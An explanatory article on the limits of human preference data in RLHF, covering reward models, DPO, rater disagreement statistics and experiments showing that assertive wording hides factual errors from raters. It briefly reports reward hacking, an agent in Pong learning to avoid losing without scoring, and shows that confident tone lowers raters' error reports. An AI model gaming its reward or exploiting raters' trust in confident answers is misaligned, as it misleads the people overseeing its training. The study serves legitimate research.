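# The limits of human preference data for training AI assistants: rater disagreement, rater expertise and what comparisons miss

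## How comparisons of answers become a training signal

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as language models, programs that learn to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This gives them wide knowledge but does not make them good assistants, so developers train them further. For this later stage, developers have relied heavily on human judgement. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The resulting records are called preference data, and the usual method of training on them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

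The method can only be as good as the judgements of the raters, the people who compare the answers, and those judgements have two weaknesses. Two raters may pick opposite answers without either being mistaken, because one likes brevity and the other likes detail. A hundred raters may also pick the same answer and all overlook the same false statement in it. Disagreement is easy to count, but finding an error that every rater missed requires a separate check of the facts.

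### One comparison, from prompt to label

Take an invented case. A user asks why it is colder in winter. The developer runs the model twice on this prompt, with some randomness in the choice of words, and gets two answers. Answer A is friendly and well organised, and explains that the Earth's orbit carries it farther from the sun in winter. Answer B is two dry sentences about the tilt of the Earth's axis. B is right. (The Earth is in fact nearest the sun in early January.)

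A rater, usually not the person who wrote the prompt, now sees the prompt and both answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step in unusual detail for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. About 40 contractors judged answers to prompts that came mostly from OpenAI's customers, and had to guess from the prompt alone what the customer wanted. They worked from written instructions, could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room, and were generally supposed to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. The instructions for the training labels put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, which gave truthfulness less weight than OpenAI wanted it to have. OpenAI reversed that order for the final evaluations, on the ground that truthfulness and harmlessness were what it really cared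 about.

Raters also work fast. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and the average comparison took three to five seconds. Text takes longer to read, but researchers still want many comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and usually collected a single label per comparison to maximise the number of comparisons.

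Some interfaces for comparing answers let the rater mark a tie, while others offer eight grades of preference and no tie. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that developers commonly reduce even graded labels to a binary choice before training. The label then shows which answer the rater preferred, but not why. Lambert adds that the preferred answer need only be better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong.

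Developers sometimes ask people for more than comparisons. OpenAI's contractors, for example, also wrote model answers, or demonstrations, for an earlier stage of InstructGPT's training. But people can often recognise a good result that they could not produce. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and steering its joints through a backflip by hand would be much harder. Absolute scores are difficult to collect because people find it hard to use a scale consistently, and Christiano and colleagues found consistent comparisons much easier to obtain. They also tested exact, computer-generated scores in place of comparisons. Comparisons still worked much better on the robotics tasks, but neither had a consistent advantage on the Atari games.

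All of that evidence concerns movement on a screen, and the argument from recognition is weaker for facts. A rater can judge a backflip by watching it, but to judge an explanation of winter, they need to already know something about the Earth's axis or take the time to look it up.

### From labels to scores

Human labels are far too scarce to guide every step of training, so developers use them to build a stand-in for the rater. This is the reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a modified last layer, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. To get from choices to numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. It takes the chance of preferring one answer to depend only on the difference between the two scores:

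P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Because only the difference counts, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. Developers then adjust the reward model to make this loss as small as possible on average over all the comparisons:

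loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

A reward model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of 0.69 on that comparison. The loss is about 0.05 if the model scores the chosen answer 3 points above the other, and about 3.05 if it scores the chosen answer 3 points below.

Suppose 100 raters see the two explanations of winter and 73 of them prefer A. The average loss is smallest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals 0.73, so the fitted gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. The gap is the same whether the 27 who chose B knew the astronomy, disliked the chatty tone, or clicked carelessly.

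The formula also implies that the chance of a mistake falls toward zero as the gap between two answers grows. Christiano and colleagues thought human raters make mistakes at a constant rate, even when the choice is obvious, so they assumed that 10% of responses are random.

### Training against the score

In the last step the language model produces answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers do not let it chase the score without limit. The standard objective is to maximise

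average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π₀ the model it started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model learned its scores.

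The second reason matters because a reward model is only roughly accurate on behavior unlike the examples it was trained on. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start of training, one agent learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to volleys that could go on forever. Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking, where the measured reward goes up but the thing it was supposed to measure does not.

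Even with a perfectly fitted reward model, the training objective can exaggerate the raters' split. At its exact optimum, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). Stiennon and colleagues used values of β between 0.05 and 0.35. With β at 0.1, the gap of 0.99 multiplies the odds by (0.73/0.27)^10, which is about 21,000. Real training runs may stop well short of the optimum. But if the two answers were about equally likely to begin with, a 73–27 split among raters pushes the model towards giving A, with its wrong account of winter, nearly always rather than 73% of the time.

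A popular variant does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective above, whose exact solution has a known form: the new model's probability for an answer is the old model's probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Turned round, this equation gives the score of an answer as β·ln(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When two answers to the same prompt meet in the Bradley-Terry formula, the extra term cancels. The model's own probabilities can therefore take the place of the scores in the loss:

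loss = −ln σ(β·ln[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β·ln[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same labels as RLHF. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and adjusts the model most on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. DPO needs no new answers during training, which saves engineering work, but it does not improve the labels, so a rater's mistake passes into the model as it would through a reward model.

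### Where developers still use human comparisons

Human comparisons are now one of several training signals. In mathematics and programming, software can check a final answer or run a set of tests, and the result can be used directly as the reward. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, lecture slides that accompany the textbook, Lambert describes preferences as the signal for questions with no such check, such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. Much of what people ask an assistant falls in between. The question about winter has a right answer, but no simple test can mark a paragraph of explanation, so a rater could easily end up judging it.

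In AI feedback, a language model ranks the answers, sometimes using a list of written principles. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, still describes RLHF as the dominant way of training on preferences, but calls AI feedback a major new trend. He reports that it is much cheaper than human labels and that, in initial studies, it performed about as well or better on benchmarks. Lambert says that the balance between human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown.

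Laboratories publish too little about their preference data for outsiders to check whether a finished commercial model reflects what its raters were supposed to reward. As of 2026, according to Lambert's textbook, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, though in his slides he writes "very few" rather than none. The largest recent public collections are the HelpSteer datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Part of the reason is commercial, since laboratories buy comparisons from specialised vendors, a smaller contract costs around $500,000, and the default terms often forbid publication. Rater instructions normally stay private as well. OpenAI released its InstructGPT instructions in 2022 and later took them down, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy. Outsiders therefore have to study raters through public datasets and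 experiments.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of reliability is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It flatters the raters, since two people who toss coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 73% of comparisons, about the rate that Ouyang and colleagues reported for InstructGPT, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.46. Correcting for chance lowers the score more when one label is much more common than the other. If both raters call 80% of answers harmless, they would agree on 68% by chance, and the same 73% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.16.

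A 73% agreement rate also differs from a 73–27 split on one pair of answers, where two raters drawn at random would agree only about 61% of the time.

### What the method takes for granted

Developers who train on comparisons assume that raters have a preference to report, that the rating task captures it, and that pooling the raters' labels recovers it. Each of these assumptions needs evidence.

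A rater who faces two nearly identical answers, or two answers on a subject he knows nothing about, may have no preference until he has to choose. Christiano and colleagues let their raters call two clips equal or say that they could not compare them, but a scale without a tie offers neither option. Lambert argues that preferences also drift during and after labelling and depend on how the choice is framed. On complex matters, he argues, they can even run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which is impossible to reproduce by giving each answer a single score.

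Even when raters do have a preference, the task may record something else. Coyne points out that an instruction to check whether answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" does not tell raters whether to judge by company policy, the community's view or their own. Having the same raters evaluate the trained model will not expose this problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, called that kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows that the model has fitted the ratings but not whether the ratings capture anything useful.

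Whether pooling is appropriate depends largely on what the raters are there to do. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, raters who supply evidence (about facts or about public opinion), and raters who decide on the public's behalf how a system should behave. If the raters stand in for the designers, a majority vote is a reasonable way to remove noise. On a question of fact, a majority vote helps only where raters tend to be right, and in the winter example it picks the wrong answer. If the raters represent the public, the dissenting 27% are part of the finding and low agreement is not a sign of bad work, so Coyne thinks measures of agreement such as kappa are out of place there.

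Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority of three labels matched the researchers' choice more often than a single label did, which is encouraging for designers who want their own judgement copied. But in their project, as in InstructGPT, most comparisons went to a single rater, so the reward model had to average over people who had mostly never judged the same pair.

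## What audits of labelled datasets show about disagreement and inconsistency

Measuring disagreement requires at least two labels on the same item, and developers often collect only one. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, note that the major public preference datasets either have a single rater per item or merge several raters' labels into one verdict. Most of what researchers know about disagreement therefore comes from a few datasets that include every rater's label and from small samples that researchers relabelled.

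In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed the individual labels behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four raters compared each pair and marked a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. HelpSteer2, from NVIDIA, has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters per pair scored each answer separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5.

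In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students on a graduate computer science course relabel 720 pairs from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, an early public collection of comparisons. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a large Chinese preference dataset with GPT-4 as the rater and asked three PhD students to judge 300 pairs as a check.

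| Items | Raters | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT comparisons (2022) | OpenAI's contractors | Agreement rate | about 73% |
| HelpSteer2 (Zhang and colleagues) | about 1,000 crowdworkers, three to five per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| MultiPref (Zhang and colleagues) | 189 crowdworkers, four per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| 720 Anthropic pairs (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | students, two per pair | Agreement rate with ties; weighted kappa | 59%; 0.40 |
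| 300 Chinese pairs (Jin and colleagues) | three PhD students | Agreement rate with ties | 77–80% |

The figures in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the datasets. Only the kappas correct for chance agreement, and because they are weighted, they also reflect how far apart two labels are. Both teams used quadratic weights, so a disagreement between a slight preference for A and a slight preference for B counts four times as much as one between a slight preference and a tie.

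Measured agreement can change by about 20 percentage points depending on how ties are counted. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students agreed 59% of the time when "no preference" counted as a separate label, and 81% of the time when it counted as compatible with any choice.

Leaving out the hard items also raises measured agreement. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the pairs on which two students disagreed most, weighted kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.64 without anyone changing a label. NVIDIA had also left the most disputed samples out of the original HelpSteer2 release, and Zhang and colleagues put them back.

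Jin and colleagues collected answers from 65 models, some of them tiny, and deliberately picked dissimilar ones, so many of their pairs probably had an obvious winner. Raters have a harder job when a developer asks them to compare two answers from the same good model.

### Why raters choose opposite answers

Zhang and colleagues define preferences as diverging when raters favour opposite answers and at least one of them holds more than a slight preference. This happens on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer instead of picking a winner, so Zhang and colleagues used the difference between the two scores, treating a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

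A single dissenter is enough to make a pair diverge, so these shares may overstate how deeply raters' tastes differ. Suppose everyone who reads a pair carefully prefers A, and each rater marks the wrong answer one time in ten. Four raters will then split on 34% of such pairs (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴), and three raters will split on 27%. The requirement of a stronger preference would remove some of these accidental splits, but slips could still account for a good part of the 39%. Slips are less likely to explain the 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2 where raters *significantly* preferred opposite answers.

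To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they could apply the list consistently. A pair can have several causes, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer introduces itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
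| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
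| Refusal for lack of ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | A mathematical answer that recommends the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier research found that raters as a group tend to prefer longer answers, but these pairs show that individuals differ over how much they want to read. The refusal rows mostly reflect the prompts. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data, where an assistant often has reason to refuse, while the HelpSteer2 sample contained no disputes over safety.

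Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from raters' individual preferences, not from mistakes. They estimate that over 75% of disagreements are influenced by factors such as verbosity, complexity and unclear prompts.

The samples are small. In a sample of 100, a share of 38% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and in a sample of 50 about 13 points. The difference between 14% and 24% for errors could easily be due to chance. The three coders agreed only moderately. When their full lists of causes had to match, their kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A related measure that gives credit for partial overlap was 0.68 on MultiPref and 0.62 on HelpSteer2.

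A bigger problem is that the list has no category for careless rating. Its category for errors covers mistakes *in the answers*, which some raters noticed or minded more than others. The coders looked for something in the prompt or the answers that could explain each disagreement. They did not measure annotation error, although Xu and colleagues cite the study as showing that it causes fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. Two answers from a language model nearly always differ in length or layout, so a coder can usually find an explanation of this kind, even when one rater clicked the wrong button. Zhang and colleagues do not report asking the raters to explain their choices.

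The study shows that raters usually had something reasonable to disagree about, which is a weaker claim than that taste caused the disagreement. The sample includes only pairs on which raters split, so the low figures for errors don't measure how common errors are in the data as a whole. A false statement that every rater overlooked would not have caused a split, so errors could be common in the data and still rarely cause disagreement.

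### Asking the same rater again

Showing a rater the same item twice can help separate preferences from mistakes. A rater who prefers short answers should still prefer them a week later, but is unlikely to repeat a misclick.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take this idea from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave answers that bore little relation to their earlier ones. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion, and researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Later psychologists described constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording can produce a different choice. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that both are common in preference data, especially on questions of value,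 and that developers should check for them before working out how to combine labels.

In the most widely used preference datasets, raters almost never see the same item twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used two others. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. To find near-repeats, the researchers converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. They set the minimum similarity at 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They counted a conflict whenever one rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this count, raters contradicted themselves on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

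Both percentages are imperfect measures of inconsistency. Of the 136 conflicts in PRISM, 135 involved identical prompts but only 65 involved identical answers. In the other 71, the answers differed at least slightly, so a sensible rater might have scored them differently. An appendix gives a much larger total of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, with conflicts on 54.9%. Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain the difference. The larger pool probably includes many pairs of quite different answers to the same prompt. If so, its conflict rate has little to do with inconsistency. Their claim that the typical PRISM rater conflicts on 56.4% of pairs also seems to come from this pool.

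All 673 observations in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues regard three pairs as equivalent. In each of the other four, they think one prompt is plainly worse, for example because it targets younger children, so a consistent rater should give the two prompts different scores. The overall count still includes those differences as conflicts. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 conflicts are gaps of more than 15 points in the direction that Ghafouri and colleagues expected. Without them, the conflict rate falls to about 20%. (The main text defines the categories differently, but only the appendix's definitions fit the total of 240.)

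The 15-point threshold is debatable as well. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a rater's paired scores. If those differences follow a bell curve around zero, about a third of them will be more than one standard deviation from zero, however steady the raters are. In a looser set of similar pairs, using a cut-off of two standard deviations of each rater's own differences lowered the conflict rate from 54.0% to 21.2% in PRISM and from 37.3% to 14.7% in PluriHarms.

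The best evidence in the study comes from the three pairs of equivalent prompts. Raters' scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 observations. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, and 24% for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater gave the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0.

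Even here, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The first reactor prompt mentions "ignoring alarms" and the second "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". An engineer would recognise both as sabotage, but someone who does not know what boron does in a reactor might take the second for a question about efficiency. The average harm rating was 15 points lower for the second, which suggests that many raters reacted to the wording in the same way. The cause could be an unstable preference or a lack of knowledge about reactors.

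### Identical items with different scores

In a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues identified 44 cases in PRISM where the same rater gave conflicting scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another rater gave scores of 89 and then 15 to an accurate answer about whether burying a geocache is allowed. A cautious reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from a single rater.

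Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to confusion or inattention, as when a rater gave 47 to an answer that merely repeated the question. They judged that only one reflected a real but unsettled view.

These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often. The researchers selected them because the scores conflicted, and don't report how many identical repeats were scored consistently. From their description, they also seem to have matched only the exchange itself, not the conversation before it. In one example, a user gives thanks for helpful advice and gets a polite reply, scored 100 in one case and 50 in the other. A rater might have been thinking of the advice, which could have been good in one conversation and poor in the other.

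The classification rests on judgement too. Ghafouri and colleagues reasoned from the start that nobody could hold a real preference about a greeting, so their finding that every conflict over a greeting or a thank-you was a non-attitude was close to guaranteed. They still treat this pattern as support for their categories. They acknowledge that they cannot observe what raters were thinking and that an empty answer and a very unstable preference can look the same.

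### What happens when inconsistent raters are left out

Ghafouri and colleagues say that for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms, leaving out the more inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether the prompt is harmful.

To measure inconsistency, the researchers sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater, they compared the spread of scores within a theme with the spread in random groups of that rater's scores. A rater who carefully distinguishes mild prompts about self-harm from severe ones can therefore count as inconsistent, while someone who gives all of them 95 counts as very consistent.

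Next, the researchers split the raters at the median into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. They repeatedly drew five raters at a time and took the majority's view of whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with draws from all the raters, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent half and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The headline figure of 18.6% may be the sum of these two separate comparisons, since 28 is 18.6% of about 150 prompts, while 17 is 18.6% of about 91. The researchers do not say how many verdicts would change if they left out half the raters at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the change is due to inconsistency.

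According to the paper's abstract, filtering also shifts average ratings by over 13 points on the 100-point scale. In section 6.3, however, 13.2 points is the gap between the average ratings of the two halves. Removing one of two equal halves moves the overall average by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

More consistent raters gave higher harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating. If this correlation reflects real instability in raters' judgments, their mistakes do not cancel out when developers average over many raters, and the pooled label is more permissive than the consistent raters would want. But the measure itself may explain part of the correlation, because a person who scores most harmful prompts close to 100 has little room to vary within a theme.

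Much of this could simply be due to bored raters, in which case developers need better attention checks, not a theory of preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently. They also find that inconsistency varies with the wording and type of content, which carelessness alone would not explain. They give no figures for the claim about attention checks, and the link with content comes partly from their own coding. Boredom could well explain the three scores for "Hello", but the reactor prompts support Ghafouri and colleagues, because bored raters should scatter their scores in both directions rather than lower the average for one wording by 15 points.

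The two explanations call for different remedies. A developer can screen out inattentive raters, but if attentive people have no view about a greeting, it makes sense to stop asking them about greetings. Screening raters by background would not help in either case, because age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

Developers could cheaply check how consistently their own raters label. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5–8% of each rater's items hidden repeats, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. On a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeats at the 5% rate would add $250 to a bill of $5,000.

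### Scores and comparisons

PRISM and PluriHarms contain scores, whereas RLHF mostly relies on comparisons, and a rater's scores can vary even when their comparisons would not. Someone who cannot decide whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 may still easily judge it better than an insult. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons more consistent than scores in work with simulated robots, and many developers have since assumed the same holds for text.

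Dsouza and Kovatchev tested the assumption directly. Their students judged the same pairs of answers in both formats, at different times and in a different order. In one format they scored each answer on its own from 1 to 5. In the other they saw both answers, chose one or neither, and said whether the difference was small or large. The students had an hour of training, but the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

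Students agreed with each other only slightly more when they compared directly than when they gave scores. When Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred each student's preference from the two scores, students agreed 54% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.38. For direct comparisons, they agreed 59% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. This makes it less likely that the inconsistency in PRISM comes only from its 100-point scale, although these figures measure agreement between students rather than each student's consistency.

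The study also found that a student's scores and direct choice gave the same result (A, B or neither) for only 60% of pairs. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one of the formats, but for 12% of pairs the student scored one answer higher but chose the other when asked directly. A developer who changed the format of the question would therefore get somewhat different training data from the same people.

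Dsouza and Kovatchev go further and argue that disagreement depends more on the format than on the item. Their evidence is that the pairs that divided students most in one format overlapped by only about 25% with those that divided them most in the other, and the correlation between the sizes of the disagreements was only 0.2. But just two students judged each pair, so chance must have strongly affected which pairs looked disputed. The overlap might also have been low if the same students had done the task twice in the same format. Dsouza and Kovatchev didn't test this, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from the format.

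### Noise, signal or no preference at all

Researchers draw opposite practical conclusions from this disagreement. The traditional view is that each item has one right label, which tired raters and unclear instructions obscure. A developer who holds this view takes the majority label, asks the raters to talk until they agree, or discards the disputed items.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, think that the right way to treat disagreement depends on the task. If two people count how often the name Susan appears in a document and get different numbers, at least one has miscounted. If they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, each is drawing on personal experience and beliefs, and Kraus and Kroll would keep both labels as information about the public. They would not keep every label, since people also misread instructions and lose concentration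 on subjective tasks.

Xu and colleagues want developers to preserve disagreement as a record of the variety of human values, not just because it might improve a model. When a system has to give a single verdict, they suggest copying courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions beside it. Merging labels removes minority views from the data used to train reward models, and Zhang and colleagues found that these models tend to favour one answer strongly even where raters were split.

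Neither treatment fully suits a comparison of two assistant answers, because one label can cover both a question of fact and a question of taste. Raters of the two explanations of winter may well differ about tone, and a developer has good reason to respect that. But a developer who preserves a vote for the friendly answer as human diversity also preserves that answer's mistake. Xu and colleagues count differences in how much weight people give to factual accuracy as legitimate. That is fair for a rater who notices an error and decides it is minor, but a rater who never noticed the error has not weighed it.

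Neither treatment helps with the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, because there is no real opinion for a majority vote to recover or a minority report to preserve. They also describe raters who are consistent but answer different questions, because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Hidden repeats would not reveal this difference, and the remedy is a clearer question.

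Raters disagree often and sometimes contradict themselves, but researchers cannot yet say what share of the disagreement in an ordinary preference dataset comes from stable differences in taste. A good experiment would send the pairs on which raters split back to the same people some weeks later, to see whether they make the same choices. None of these studies does this at scale. Zhang and colleagues had several raters per pair but only one label from each, and Ghafouri and colleagues had a modest number of repeated scores.

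### Agreement is not correctness

If every rater had chosen the friendly explanation of winter, the pair would have passed every check described so far.

Strict instructions can produce this kind of empty agreement. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting their coders to agree, and succeeded. But the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about a lawman, and few viewers would have agreed with that.

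Language models agree with one another more than people do. On the 300 Chinese pairs, Jin and colleagues compared their three students with GPT-4 and five open models from 2024. Any two models agreed on 90–96% of the pairs, against 77–80% for any two students. The models may be better judges, or they may make the same mistakes because they were trained on similar text. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that models agreed with each other more than their students did, and they warn that this may be a sign of bias and a lack of diversity.

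Asking raters directly whether an answer is correct does not solve the problem. According to Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 found that raters' judgements of an answer's correctness almost perfectly matched their judgements of its overall quality. Raters may notice errors and mark the answer down, or they may assume that an answer they like is correct. The ratings look the same either way, so researchers have to give raters answers with known errors to tell which explanation is right.

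## What controlled rating experiments show about factual errors and confident wording

Experiments can show more than audits because researchers can control how the answers differ and check the facts themselves. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports two experiments on how raters treat errors.

### Which errors lower an overall score

The first experiment used 900 texts, most of them answers from four language models and the rest human-written references. The models had to summarise a news article, write a product description from a specification, or answer a how-to question from the website wikiHow. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual errors, inconsistency (misrepresenting something in the request), repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. A different group gave the same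 texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Counting quality checks, the two groups made 4,440 annotations.

Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts a text's overall score from its errors, so that each error's weight is the number of points it takes off the score. Refusals had the largest weight, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered the score by much less. Four of the ten error types had no weight, but they were too rare for this to mean much. Rarity does not explain why factual errors had a smaller weight than refusals, because the crowd marked about 6% of the texts as factually wrong and only about 2% as refusals.

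The regression can't show that people care little about falsehoods, because one group gave the overall scores and another looked for errors. The error markers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The scorers' instructions didn't mention checking, and a scorer who didn't know that a claim was false had no reason to mark it down. Raters also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance much like kappa), and unreliable labels tend to push a regression weight towards zero.

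### True answers to the wrong question

Hosking and colleagues also included some answers that a model had written for a different request, which they call distractors. An accurate recipe for sloe gin, for example, would be irrelevant to a request to summarise a news story, but it would still be accurate.

The distractors served as an attention check, and raters scored them lower than the proper answer more than 97% of the time. Raters also correctly marked the distractors as less relevant and no more repetitive. But they reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request.

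Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick impression of an answer and then find faults to match it. But raters may have had good reason to mark some of these faults. If the request describes a pair of headphones and the answer says the product holds two litres of water, a rater could fairly call that false.

The result helps explain why raters' judgements of correctness and overall quality almost perfectly matched in HelpSteer2. Raters' overall impression of a response can evidently drive their correctness score. A developer who adds a factual accuracy rating to the form may therefore just collect the overall score again.

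### How tone affects the errors that raters report

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to change the tone of the models' answers. In separate instructions, they told the models to sound cautious and uncertain, as if they did not know the topic; to sound authoritative and persuasive; to use very simple language; or to use very technical language. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated 1,500 answers for errors, for overall quality, and for assertiveness and complexity. To estimate how many errors the answers really contained, the three researchers labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

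The table gives the share of answers with an error according to the crowd and according to the researchers. It leaves out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowd | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
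| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The crowd reported far fewer errors than the researchers whatever the instruction. It also got the effect of tone backwards, reporting about three times as many factual errors in cautious answers as in assertive ones, while the researchers found twice as many in the assertive ones.

The percentages are rough because the 300 examples were split among five instructions. Each percentage is based on about 60 examples, so a figure near 20% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The difference between cautious and assertive answers is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between assertive and ordinary answers is not. The evidence that caution makes raters suspicious is therefore stronger than the evidence that extra assertiveness makes them less alert.

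The crowd's percentages probably understate how well individual raters did. Hosking and colleagues used the most common of the four marks given to each answer, so an error that only one of the four raters noticed does not appear in the table.

The cautious instruction changed more than tone. It raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the cautious answers that remained tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The paper's "expert" labels came from the researchers themselves, who knew the hypothesis and are language researchers, not specialists in cooking or headphones. They acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

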